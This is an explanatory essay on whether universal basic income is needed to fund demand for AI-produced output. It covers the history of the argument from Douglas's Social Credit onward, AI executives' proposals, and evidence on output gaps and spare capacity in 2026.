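# Universal basic income as a way to fund demand for what AI can produce

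## What the claim says and the economics it uses

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment that a government makes to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. People usually argue for it as a way to reduce poverty or share wealth more evenly. Some advocates also argue that it would make the economy grow. They say that machines, especially artificial intelligence, can make more than households can afford to buy, and that cash for everyone would let firms make and sell the extra output. The futurist Martin Ford summarizes this argument in Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, saying it is fine if machines make everything, but "people have to have money to buy it."

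In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas presents the argument as a parable about an island with 100 workers and 10 owners of capital. Everyone lives on fish and coconuts. The workers spend all their wages on them, while each owner wants no more than ten of each a day. Then someone invents nets that fish by themselves, and later a harvester that picks coconuts, which leaves the workers with no wages to spend. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but they make only 200 because that is all the owners want.

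On the island, giving the workers cash starts the machines up again. This looks easy because the machines need no fuel, their owners never want anything new, and nobody has to fund the payments. Imas doubts that a real economy would shrink as the island's does, though he thinks weak demand could slow its growth.

### Two meanings of "funding"

The word "funding" causes trouble in this debate, because writers use it for two flows of money that run in opposite directions.

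"Fund" sometimes means that UBI gives households the money to buy what AI produces. Crocker uses the word this way in *Universal basic income and macro models*, which argues for basic income "to fund consumer demand". Crocker would pay for it with newly created government money (monetary financing), so the money need not come from AI profits.

At other times they mean that AI funds the UBI, with the government taxing the profits from AI, or owning a share of them, and paying out the proceeds. Whether anyone would buy the output is a separate question. For example, *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) models an economy in which the public captures AI "rents", meaning profits above what competition would normally allow, and calculates how capable AI has to become before those rents cover a meaningful UBI. As a worst case, it assumes that automation creates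 no new kinds of job.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, writes that the heads of AI companies want basic income partly to supply "needed demand". But in the passage Knight quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discusses long-term income support for displaced workers, paid for by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. He does not claim there that output would otherwise go unsold. The former US labour secretary Robert Reich (2026) holds both ideas in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*. He asks where the customers will come from, then suggests a UBI financed by high taxes on the profits of the biggest corporations, or by dividends from a public fund that owns half of all AI shares.

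### What counts as a UBI

Widerquist (2024), in *The Debate Over the Definition of Basic Income*, writes that people in the basic income movement agree that a basic income is regular, permanent, individual, universal, unconditional and paid in cash. "Permanent" means lasting a substantial time, though not necessarily for life. They disagree about whether an income-tested grant can count and whether the payment must be large enough to live on. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), the movement's international body, rules out means tests but sets no minimum amount. By BIEN's definition, a few dollars a month is a basic income, though it would do almost nothing to raise demand.

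A negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold and taxes people above it, can leave everyone with the same money as a UBI. Suppose a government pays each adult $10,000 a year and taxes all earnings at 25%. Someone with no earnings ends up with $10,000, and someone who earns $40,000 pays $10,000 in tax and breaks even. A negative income tax that pays $10,000 to people with no earnings, and withdraws 25 cents of it for each dollar earned, gives the same result with much less money changing hands. Quartz cites an estimate of $3 trillion a year for a $10,000 payment in the United States, but that is the gross cost, the sum of all the payments. The net cost, which counts only what people receive beyond the extra tax they pay, is a better guide to the effect on spending because households spend from what they have left after tax.

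A stimulus payment is made once, usually in a recession, so its boost to spending fades. Unemployment benefit goes to people who have lost a job, normally for a limited time and on condition that they look for another. Total spending on it rises automatically with unemployment, but the benefit generally doesn't reach workers whose pay has fallen or graduates who have never been hired.

Public discussion often blurs these distinctions. The International Monetary Fund's explainer *What Is Universal Basic Income?* (2018) notes that people have applied the label to very different programmes, including a short trial in Finland that paid only a selected group of unemployed people.

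### A small economy with idle machines

An invented town can illustrate most of the economics. It has 100 residents: 80 workers and 20 factory owners. The town does not trade with anyone outside it, and for now its prices are fixed.

The factories can turn out $100,000 of goods a week on a sustained basis without pushing up inflation. This is the town's potential output. What they do turn out depends on aggregate demand, the total spending on the town's goods and services. (In a real country, that means spending by households, firms, government and foreigners.)

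Workers receive 60% of the town's income as wages, so the labour share is 60%. Out of each extra dollar, a worker spends 90 cents and an owner spends 40. These fractions are their marginal propensities to consume (MPCs). Each dollar of output therefore leads to 54 cents of spending by workers and 16 cents by owners, 70 cents in all. The town also has $27,600 a week of spending that does not depend on current income, mostly firms' investment. Output settles where it equals spending, at $92,000:

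$$27{,}600 + 0.7 \times 92{,}000 = 92{,}000$$

The town could make $100,000, so it has an output gap of −8%. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2024) describes potential output as the benchmark for judging this balance of demand and supply. A negative gap means slack, while a positive gap that lasts tends to push prices up. Jahan and Mahmud's *The Output Gap* explains that the gap can't be observed directly because economists can only estimate potential output, and their estimates are least reliable for the recent past. This makes it harder to use the gap to set a payment.

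Now the government creates $3,000 of new money a week and pays every resident $30. The residents spend $2,400 of it and save the rest. Those purchases become somebody's income, and the town spends 70% of that, or $1,680, then 70% of the $1,680, and so on. The rounds add up to $8,000, which closes the gap. Krugman and Wells's introductory textbook (Macmillan) gives the general rule that the multiplier on new spending is 1/(1 − MPC), here 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Relative to the $3,000 transfer, the multiplier is only about 2.7, because residents save part of the cash before the first purchase. Real multipliers are usually much smaller than either figure, since taxes, imports and rising prices reduce what the later rounds add.

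A $60 payment would push spending to $108,000, which is more than the town can make, and prices would have to start moving. (Supporters of a "calibrated" basic income would raise the payment only until that happens.)

If the government uses taxes instead of new money, the result depends on who pays:

| How the town pays for the $3,000 | Change in weekly output |
|---|---|
| New money | +$8,000 |
| Tax on owners only | +$4,000 |
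| Equal tax of $30 on every resident | none |
| Tax on workers only | −$1,000 |

The tax on owners combines the two meanings of funding, since profits pay for the UBI and the UBI pays for purchases. Owners pay $3,000 in tax, get $600 back as residents, and earn $1,600 more in profit from the extra sales, which leaves them $800 a week worse off even though the town is producing more. Reich hopes AI's leaders will realise how much they need customers with money. They may, but in this example owners as a group cannot profit by paying for their own sales unless the higher sales also lead to new investment.

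The labour share matters because workers and owners spend at different rates. If automation cut it from 60% to 50% and nothing else changed, the town's output would fall to about $78,900, though its factories would be unchanged. *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED site, defines the labour share as labour compensation divided by the current-dollar value of output. In the United States, it fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), and then to 52.8% in the second quarter (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The third-quarter figure of 49.6% in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) is employee compensation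 as a share of gross domestic income, so it does not continue the same series.

Most of that decline came before today's AI. A falling share also doesn't prove that spending is too low, because in a real economy prices fall, owners invest, and people find new things to buy.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The economy has unused capacity, or soon will.
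2. The capacity is idle because households spend too little, and automation makes the shortfall worse.
3. Unconditional cash raises total spending, even after counting the effects of whatever pays for it.
4. The extra spending raises output more than prices, and the payment does not shrink supply, for instance by leading people to work less.
5. UBI does this better than the alternatives.

Together, premises 1 and 2 mean that the economy has a demand problem. If premises 3 and 4 are also true, a UBI would make the economy produce more. The conclusion that a government worried about demand should choose a UBI also requires premise 5.

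If premise 1 is false, there is no idle capacity for the payment to put to use. The payment can still move goods from one household to another, but otherwise it raises prices. Crocker likes Keynes's line "Anything we can actually do, we can afford". The word "actually" is important here, because a model that could do the work of a million accountants adds nothing to potential output until somebody has the chips and electricity to run it. If the idle capacity is only a forecast, the premise supports getting a payment system ready, but not starting the payments now.

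Premise 2 can fail in more than one way. Machines may stand idle because they lack power or permits, in which case giving households cash does not help. Or spending may be weak for a reason unrelated to automation, such as a slump in business investment. Cash could still make up the shortfall in spending, but a temporary payment would be enough, so there would be no case for a permanent one.

Some economists reject the premise. In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tyler Cowen answers no. He relies on Say's law, which holds that production generates enough income to buy what is produced. He argues that if AI's owners are earning billions, somebody must be buying the output, and that prices will fall until most people can afford a good deal of it. Crocker instead imagines a fully automated economy with no wages, where goods could reach people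 only through vouchers and UBI would equal 100% of GDP. But the machines' owners would still earn profits, which they could spend or invest. The thought experiment shows that people without property would need some other source of income. It would also have to assume that owners leave much of their money idle to show that output would go unsold.

The town's table shows how premise 3 can fail. With an equal tax on everyone, or a tax on workers alone, the payment arrives every week but output does not rise. A UBI funded by a tax on the better-off might still change who buys what, with more groceries sold and fewer yachts, but the claim that it makes the economy larger would no longer hold.

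When premise 4 fails, total spending rises in dollars, but people get little more for it. Either sellers raise prices, or the payment leads enough people to cut their hours that potential output falls. In the second case, the output gap can close without anyone producing more, so a government that watched only the gap might mistake this for success.

Economists who accept all the other premises may still dispute premise 5. To raise demand, a central bank can cut interest rates, and a government can raise unemployment benefit or fund public works. Imas, who takes the demand problem seriously, would rather give citizens inalienable stakes in a public wealth fund that pays dividends. If premise 5 is false, the demand problem remains and a UBI might still help, but the government has a better tool.

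### Arguments for UBI that do not depend on this one

This argument is about efficiency and does not depend on who deserves the money. The reasoning is that the economy is wasting capacity and cash would put it to use. If owners spent more of an extra dollar than workers do, the same reasoning would favour sending the cash to owners.

Most of the usual arguments for a UBI are not about funding demand. The IMF explainer reports the argument that universal payments reach poor people whom means-tested programmes miss because of stigma or weak administration. In *AI, the Future of Work*, Mureithi (2026) distinguishes paying people because AI took their jobs from giving everyone a share in the productivity AI creates, and prefers the broader aim. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) begins with purchasing power, arguing that households with less income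 spend less and businesses lose customers, but then rests the case on security, individual freedom and a fairer distribution of wealth.

Those reasons could hold even in an economy with no slack, but slack affects whether other people have to give something up. In the town at $92,000 a week, a poor household can eat better without anyone else eating worse, because the extra food comes from idle capacity. At $100,000, the food has to come out of someone else's consumption or out of investment. A person who cares about poverty may well think that worth doing, but supporters then have to defend it as a transfer.

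## Who makes the argument, and in what versions

The argument is about a century old. In *Social Credit* (1924), the British engineer Clifford Hugh Douglas claimed that industry could produce more than the world could consume, with at most a quarter of the available workers working seven hours a day. He thought goods went unsold because households lacked money, which he compared to tickets. He also thought people should see unemployment as a sign of economic progress.

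### Douglas and the A+B theorem

Douglas believed his A+B theorem of 1920 proved that the money must always fall short. Pullen and Smith (1994) set out the theorem in *Major Douglas and the Banks*. A firm makes some payments to individuals, as wages, salaries and dividends (A), and others to outside organisations, for things like raw materials and bank charges (B). The price of its goods has to cover A + B, but individuals have received only A, so they cannot buy everything on sale.

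Almost all economists reject this theorem, because money that one business pays another also becomes household income. Suppose a bakery sells $100 of bread, pays $60 to its staff and owners, and pays $40 to a farm for wheat. The bakery's staff and owners can't buy all the bread with their $60, but the farm passes the $40 on to its own workers and owners, so households as a group have $100. The farm's workers may have spent last month's wages before the bread reaches the shop, but by then the farm is paying them for next month's wheat.

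Keynes thought the theorem contained "much mere mystification", but he saw a better argument related to it. Suppose the bakery sets aside $10 of its costs to replace its oven one day. Nobody receives that $10 this year, so households have only $90 to spend on $100 of bread. Keynes replied that even then, another firm may be buying an oven now, or households may spend more than usual. Whether the money falls short depends on how much people and firms save and invest, which changes from year to year. Douglas treated a shortfall that can happen in a slump as a permanent result of how prices are set.

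Douglas's remedy followed from the supposed law. He thought the country as a whole had too little purchasing power, so he wanted the government to create new money. He saw little point in taxing the rich, and cited an estimate that sharing out all British family income above £160 a year would add only £25 to the average family's income. The 1933 revised edition of *Social Credit* includes a draft scheme for Scotland. The government would value the country's capital, including its people, and pay out 1% of the total each year in equal shares as a "national dividend". Shoppers would also get back at least 25% of what they paid at registered businesses.

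Douglas expected the dividend to exceed £300 a year per family. The estimate he cited implies that an equal share of British income before the First World War was at most about £185 a family, or £370 after prices had doubled, so the dividend would have been close to a second average income. Only a country with enormous idle capacity could have paid that without inflation. The scheme was also not quite a UBI, because anyone whose other income exceeded four times the dividend would get nothing, and for the first five years anyone who refused a job in their usual trade could lose it.

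A Social Credit government came to power in Alberta, Canada, in the 1930s after promising dividends of $25 a month. It failed to pay them, and its backbenchers revolted in 1937. Douglas turned increasingly to antisemitic conspiracy theories about bankers. Keynes still ranked him as a private in a "brave army of heretics" who had noticed that an economy can suffer from too little demand, though Pullen and Smith think he deserved a higher rank.

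### Jobs as the way money reaches customers

Later writers dropped the theorem and argued more simply that money might fall short because most people get theirs from jobs. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on three upheavals, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its word for automation by computers and self-regulating machines. The committee expected cybernation to bring almost unlimited productive capacity while requiring fewer and fewer workers. It proposed public works, low-cost housing and redistribution of income.

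In support of the committee, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) argued that abundance comes from eliminating jobs, yet people need jobs to earn the incomes that let them consume. It concluded that capitalism could not resolve this paradox.

The forecast was wrong. The sociologist Daniel Bell later wrote that the cybernetic revolution "quickly proved to be illusory", with no spectacular jumps in productivity, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *The Triple Revolution*. The machines the committee had in mind never arrived, so the failed forecast doesn't refute its reasoning. But it is a reason to ask for evidence that machines are displacing workers before paying for a remedy.

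Martin Ford has made much the same case about AI for more than 15 years. He argues that if jobs stop giving consumers purchasing power, something else has to. In his interview with Quartz, he adds that AI threatens well-paid office workers first, and that the top 10% of American earners account for nearly half of consumer spending. Ford also fears that AI could become good enough to replace these workers before it is good enough to make the economy grow much, and that the resulting recession could slow AI itself.

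If a household with two adults loses a $250,000 income, a flat payment of $10,000 per adult replaces only 8% of it. But people who kept their jobs would receive the payment too, so the effect on total demand depends on how all the spending lost compares with the net spending added. Even if the totals match, a country that buys fewer business-class flights and more groceries will need different firms and different workers.

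### Crocker and Santens: a shortfall that has already begun

In *The Affordability of Basic Income. A radical heterodox economics view*, Geoff Crocker (2017) argues that technology raises output relative to wages, so wages can buy a shrinking share of what the economy makes. He claims that this is already well under way, and tests the idea on British data. Until 1995, wages and self-employment income covered consumer spending. By 2016 they came to £1.04 trillion against spending of £1.22 trillion, and pensions, benefits, dividends and consumer credit filled the gap. Crocker concludes that some income from outside work has become an economic necessity, and that a basic income would be a fairer and safer source of it than dividends or debt.

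The figures support only the weaker claim that consumers had other sources of money. They don't show that firms were left with goods they couldn't sell. On Crocker's own numbers, labour income and the £294 billion of other income add up to more than consumers spent, though taxes may explain the difference. The gap would also grow in a country with a rising number of pensioners, even without automation. His case is stronger on borrowing. If households kept spending only by taking on debt, as he thinks they did before the crisis of 2007, demand was weaker than it looked. Crocker acknowledges the limits of the test, for which he lacked the exact data he wanted.

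Crocker later pointed to a simulation by the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics, which added a basic income funded by new money to a model of the British economy. He reports that the extra spending first used up spare capacity and then encouraged investment, without runaway inflation or devaluation. One would expect this result if the economy had spare capacity to begin with, but whether it does is disputed.

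The basic income advocate Scott Santens makes an argument that doesn't depend on automation having had any effect yet. In *Why We Need Modern Monetary Theory (MMT)* (2021), he draws on a school of economics which holds that a government with its own currency can always create the money it spends. On this view, the limit on spending is what the economy can supply, and taxes serve partly to remove money before prices rise. Santens compares the economy to a bathtub. Government spending fills it, taxes drain it, and inflation is the overflow. He says the tub grows as the water nears the brim, because firms with more customers than they can serve invest in more capacity.

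He thinks the American tub was far from full. Factories and other industrial plants were running at 76% of capacity, compared with 89% in 1973. Economists had also lowered their estimates of potential output, which Santens blames on decades of stagnant incomes and too few customers. If he is right, a measured output gap understates what the economy could do, since weak demand has already shrunk the yardstick. He would set a UBI as high as it can go without pushing inflation past its target. (The Greshm Institute's calibrated basic income follows a similar rule.)

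Santens's estimate of the payment is much less convincing. He used a rough calculation based on the Second World War to suggest that the United States might be able to run a deficit of 27% of GDP, or $6 trillion a year, enough for $24,000 per adult. That assumes the government spends the whole deficit on cheques and that banks stop adding to the money supply. The wartime economy also had rationing and price controls, and much of what it made went to the armed forces rather than shoppers. Santens was reassured that inflation was only 1.36% at the end of 2020, after a year of huge deficits. But by 2022 American inflation had reached a forty-year high, though the deficits were only one of the causes.

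### Four versions of the claim

People who say that AI calls for a basic income may be asserting any of four things. The names here are only labels.

| Version | What it asserts | When the payment should start |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI will take away wages, and cash will keep households spending | When wage income falls |
| Slack | Firms could make and sell more today if households had more cash | Now |
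| Abundance | AI will produce so much that the cash cannot cause inflation | Once output has surged |
| Sharing | Everyone should receive part of the gains from AI | Whenever there are gains to share |

Ford, Reich and the 1964 committee hold the replacement version. Santens holds the slack version, and Douglas held a more extreme form of it. Crocker holds both, since he expects automation to worsen a shortfall that he thinks already exists.

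The versions need different evidence. An economist could accept the replacement version and still oppose starting a UBI this year, because wages have not yet collapsed. The slack version could be true without AI, and estimates of today's output gap are direct evidence for or against it. The abundance version is a claim about prices. If true, it would support premise 4, that extra spending raises output more than prices, but it does not imply that goods would go unsold without UBI payments. The sharing version does not depend on any of the five premises, so its popularity among AI executives is not evidence that the economy lacks buyers.

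### What AI leaders have said

Dario Amodei has slowly warmed to UBI. The Observer once reported him calling it "better than nothing" but "kind of dystopian". According to the blog post *UBI* (2025), he proposed a "token tax" on AI companies, including his own, in May 2025 to help offset job losses. In his fullest statement, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he puts measures to protect employment first, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. He turns to UBI only for the case where AI permanently reduces the need for workers.

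Amodei's reasons are those of the sharing version. He worries about an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", where growth comes easily but its benefits are hard to spread. This is nearly the opposite of the worry that there will be too few customers. He comes closest to that worry when he urges governments to coordinate economic support because employment crises can spread across borders, but he doesn't say that lost spending spreads them.

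Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* has the same order of priorities across its three scenarios. At roughly 5% unemployment, it suggests measures such as training grants and wage insurance. At 10%, it suggests expanded unemployment insurance. It includes basic income only in the scenario of "unprecedented" unemployment, as one option alongside public wealth funds and other ways of sharing equity.

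In July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was still "kind of excited" about giving everybody money, according to Quartz. By May 2026, Knight reports, he had told *The Atlantic* that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and that he now preferred to give people a stake in what AI produces, which could mean shares in a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute". Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* describes universal basic compute as a slice of a future AI model's computing power, which people could use, resell or give away.

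OpenAI had already called for a public wealth fund in April 2026. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes the company's aim that citizens should "directly share in the upside" of growth, and says the fund might pay its returns to them in cash. He adds that Altman has elsewhere suggested financing such a fund by taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. These proposals belong to the sharing version of the argument. Cash from the fund might well support spending, but neither Altman nor OpenAI bases the proposal on that.

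One of Altman's remarks does touch on demand. He predicted that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). Prices can fall because goods have become cheap to make, which leaves people better off, or because customers have run out of money, which is what Ford fears. Altman was talking about learning to manage abundance, so he probably meant the first. He also said that nobody knows what to do about the shift of power from labour to capital.

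Elon Musk gives the clearest abundance version of the argument. In April 2026 he called for a "universal high income" through federal cheques and said that AI and robots would produce so much that the cheques would not cause inflation, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. The philosopher Karl Widerquist replied in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026) that this was possible but naive. Musk proposes the cheques as a response to unemployment and does not claim that the robots would go unused without them.

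The Basic Income Earth Network has no single position on this argument. Its website has published demand arguments by Knight and Mureithi, with a notice that articles do not necessarily express the organisation's views. Mureithi also warns that basic income could become a convenient way for powerful companies to win acceptance for disruption while keeping the ownership and profits.

### What the companies stand to gain

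This suspicion is reasonable. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* notes that Musk would make a lot of money if his Optimus robots replaced human workers, and voters may object less to the robots if they expect a generous cheque. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in Quartz, likens UBI to the "bread and circuses" that Roman rulers used to keep the public quiet. In Goldman (2026), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, critics call OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Gardels shares some of the distrust, but thinks the ideas deserve consideration because politicians have produced nothing as comprehensive.

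Paying people in compute would serve OpenAI more directly, since it would make its own product part of the safety net. A commentator in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* warns that such schemes could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations. Anthropic's position is mixed. The taxes Amodei proposes would fall on his own company, and Anthropic has committed $350 million to policy research and a fellowship programme. But it also complains that existing public investment accounts cannot own stakes in AI companies, and it wants to widen what they may hold, which would bring new buyers for AI shares.

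The companies also have an interest in how much they give up. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump said in June 2026 he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public. Stanford writes in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* that Altman has discussed handing over a stake in OpenAI, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants every major AI lab to put half its stock into a public fund. At Altman's 2.5% a year, transferring half the stock would take at least twenty years.

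## How much unused capacity an economy has

Scott Santens would start the payments now because he thinks the American economy has plenty of unused capacity. Most official estimates in 2026 put that capacity at about zero or less. These estimates could be wrong, since economists have both badly overestimated and badly underestimated potential output.

### How economists estimate potential output

The most common method uses a production function, an equation that links output to the labour and equipment that go into it. A simple version is:

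$$Y = A\,K^{0.4}\,L^{0.6}$$

Here Y is output, K is the stock of buildings and machines, L is hours worked, and A is productivity, or how much the economy produces from given inputs. To estimate potential output, economists replace actual hours with the hours people would work in normal times, and actual productivity with its trend. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the output that "a high rate of use" of labour and capital would produce, according to FRED's *Real Potential Gross Domestic Product (GDPPOT)* (2026). That is well below what a country could produce in wartime.

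Normal hours of work are hard to estimate. In November 2026, 61.8% of Americans aged 16 and over had a job or were looking for one, down from 62.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). If the people who left have retired for good, potential output has fallen. If they would come back for a decent job, normal hours are about 1.1% higher than in the first case, and the equation above gives potential output about 0.7% higher, a difference at least as large as many of the output gaps economists argue over.

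Statistical filters avoid this judgement by drawing a smooth line through past GDP and treating it as potential output. The best known, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, balances how closely the line follows the data against how smooth it is. After a long slump, the line bends down towards the lower GDP figures, so the filter understates how much capacity is unused.

A quicker check compares unemployment with the lowest rate that would not push inflation up. By the economist Arthur Okun's rule of thumb, output is about 2% above potential for each percentage point that unemployment is below that rate. In September 2026, Federal Reserve officials put the long-run unemployment rate at 4.2%. Actual unemployment was 4.0%, so by Okun's rule, output was about 0.4% above potential.

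Santens's figure of 76% is for capacity utilisation, the share of sustainable capacity that factories, mines and utilities are using. The long-run American average is just under 80%, because firms keep some spare capacity for busy periods and breakdowns. Most of the unused 24% is therefore normal, and utilisation is about four points below its average. The measure covers less than a fifth of the economy and leaves out hospitals, restaurants and landlords.

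Economists later revise all of these estimates a lot. In *产出缺口视角下，中国经济如何破局*, an article on China's output gap, the Chinese economist Guan Tao (2026) describes a 2020 IMF working paper that compared first and revised estimates for 197 countries between 1995 and 2018. The median gap was −0.7% at first and −0.1% after revision, mostly because economists changed their estimates of potential growth. The first estimates therefore tended to show more slack than the revised ones.

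Overestimating unused capacity can lead to inflation. Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, reviewed the figures American policymakers had in the 1970s. The policymakers believed the economy was far below potential because they had not yet noticed that productivity growth had slowed. Their policies to use up the slack fed inflation instead. A government that set a UBI by the output gap could make the same mistake.

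### The figures in late 2026

In February, Econbrowser's *Output Gaps, Again* (2026) compared several estimates for the United States. The gaps based on the CBO's figures and on the Federal Reserve's main model were both above +1%, while the OECD forecast zero for 2026. Part of the positive gap came from the tax and spending law of 2025. Without it, the CBO-based gap would have fallen to about 0.2% by the end of 2026. Guan reports that the IMF expects a gap of zero every year until 2031. However, forecasters often just assume that a gap will close.

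Newer data have not settled how much unused capacity the economy has. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter, 0.9 percentage points above the first estimate, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026). That revision alone adds about 0.2% of GDP to the measured gap.

The unemployment rate of 4.0% suggests that there is little slack. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, thinks employers are running out of people to hire: "Few idle folks are available to put to work to make more GDP" (quoted in Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But hourly pay rose by only 3.0% over the year, while prices rose by 3.7%. If workers were that scarce, employers would probably be raising pay faster. *The U.S. Economy*, a New York Fed presentation by Athreya, Li and Jao (2026), shows that an index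 of labour-market tightness was slightly below its historical average in August.

Inflation is above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, which would normally be good evidence against slack, but some of it comes from tariffs and expensive energy, which can raise prices even in a weak economy. The economist Robin Brooks argues that the major economies have slack and that it will stop oil costs from spreading to other prices, according to EconoTimes' *Brooks Says Economic Slack Makes a Renewed Inflation Scare Unlikely* (2026). He points out that GDP in the United States, the euro area, Britain and China is below its pre-pandemic trend. Comparing GDP with its trend is a kind of filter, and it measures slack only if the old trend would have continued.

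The euro area may have little unused capacity, even though it is growing slowly. The European Commission's *Autumn 2026 Economic Forecast shows continued growth amid higher inflation* (2026) puts growth in 2026 at 1.2%, inflation at 3.2% and unemployment at 6.4%. Unemployment is close to its lowest since the euro began, and the Commission expects it to rise only slightly by 2028.

Premise 1 fits China much better. The IMF put China's output gap at −1% for 2025, and consumer prices rose only 0.9% in the first three quarters of 2026. The size of the gap is a guess even there, since the forecasts of China's potential growth that Guan collects range from about 4.4% to about 8% a year.

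### People whom the unemployment rate leaves out

The official unemployment rate counts only people who are available for work and have recently looked for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counted 5.5 million Americans outside the labour force who wanted a job, and 4.5 million part-time workers who wanted full-time work. A very generous estimate of the spare labour would put nearly all of them to work:

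| Change | People affected | Equivalent in average jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment falls to 3.5% | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |
| Everyone outside the labour force who wants a job gets one | 5.5 million | 5.5 million |
| Each involuntary part-timer works 15 more hours a week | 4.5 million | 2.0 million |

That comes to 8.4 million jobs, or about 5% of current employment. Output would rise by about 3% if the existing machines were already busy, and by up to 5% if the new workers had idle machines to use.

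The realistic figure is much smaller. In February 2020, when unemployment was 3.5% and employers were hiring eagerly, about 5 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job, and 4.4 million part-timers wanted full-time work. Some of these people are ill, studying or caring for someone, and others live far from the vacancies. If unemployment and both of these groups shrank to their February 2020 levels, employment would rise by only about 1%.

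Still, official benchmarks for unemployment have been too high before. In late 2012, most Federal Reserve officials thought the lowest sustainable unemployment rate was between 5.2% and 6%. By the end of 2019, unemployment was 3.5% and inflation was still under 2%. By Okun's rule, a two-point error in the benchmark would mean overlooking idle capacity worth about 4% of GDP. Santens also rightly objects to the idea that Black unemployment can't go below 10%. It was 6.4% in November 2026.

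### Secular stagnation

Some economists think slack can last for decades. Alvin Hansen proposed this idea, called secular stagnation, in 1938. He feared that slower population growth and a shortage of new industries would leave firms with too little to invest in. The long boom after the Second World War proved him wrong, but Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, revived the idea in 2013.

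In Summers's version, the problem is the natural interest rate, the real rate at which spending matches potential output. If people want to save a lot and firms want to invest little, this rate can fall below zero. A central bank can't usefully cut its rate much below zero, so it can't make borrowing cheap enough to restore demand. The 2010s looked much like this, with very low interest rates, weak growth and inflation below target.

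The situation in 2026 is nearly the reverse. The Federal Reserve has begun raising rates again, and ten-year US government bonds yielded around 5.1% when the European Commission finished its autumn forecast. High bond yields partly reflect how much governments and companies are borrowing. But if American demand were too weak, the Federal Reserve would have plenty of room to cut rates.

AI may also be removing one of Hansen's causes, since data centres give firms something very expensive to invest in. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, covers the kinds of investment that an AI boom should raise, such as data centres, computers and software. This investment added 0.76 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025, compared with about 0.4 in an average year from 2007 to 2019. Some of the equipment was imported,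 which reduces the effect on American output.

### Whether strong demand makes an economy bigger

Santens's strongest argument is that an economy's capacity grows when demand rises. Economists call the opposite case hysteresis, in which a temporary slump does lasting damage. People who are out of work lose skills and contacts, and firms cancel factories and research. Potential output then falls too, so the measured gap between actual and potential output closes without anyone going back to work.

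Laurence Ball (2014) estimated how much potential output 23 countries lost because of the 2008–09 recession by comparing the path estimated in 2007 with later estimates. The average loss was 8.4%, ranging from almost nothing in Australia and Switzerland to more than 30% in Greece, Hungary and Ireland. In most countries, potential output had fallen almost as much as actual output.

This may explain the IMF's pattern of disappearing slack. Economists may have been too optimistic about potential output, or they may have been right until the slump reduced it. Ball's method can't fully separate these possibilities, because the boom could have inflated the 2007 estimates. For the United States, John Fernald and three colleagues (2017) found that productivity growth and labour-force participation had been weakening for reasons mostly unrelated to the financial crisis.

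*The Long-Run Effects of Monetary Policy*, by Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor, offers a better test of cause and effect. A country that fixes its currency to another country's has to follow that country's interest rates, even when they don't suit its own economy, so these rate changes work a little like an experiment. Using data going back to the nineteenth century, the economists found that higher rates reduced output, capital and productivity for more than a decade. They did not find that lower rates produced similar gains. Avoiding a slump may therefore protect an economy's capacity, even if extra spending in normal times does not add to it.

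Some evidence supports the more hopeful view. Daniele Girardi, Walter Paternesi Meloni and Antonella Stirati (2020) studied 94 large surges in demand in 34 rich countries between 1960 and 2015. Ten years later, GDP, employment and the capital stock were still higher, and inflation had not risen permanently. However, a country's exports can surge because its firms have become better at making things, so higher capacity may have helped cause the surges in demand.

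Verdoorn's law is an older reason for optimism. In 1949 the Dutch economist P. J. Verdoorn found that when industrial output rose by 10%, output per worker tended to rise by about 4.5%. Firms with more orders can make longer production runs, learn from experience and buy newer machines. If this held for the whole economy, the generous 5% of extra labour could eventually produce nearly 10% more output. But causation can run the other way here too, since efficient factories win more customers. Verdoorn was also studying industry, while households would spend much of a UBI on rent, food and care, where doubling the number of customers does less to cut costs.

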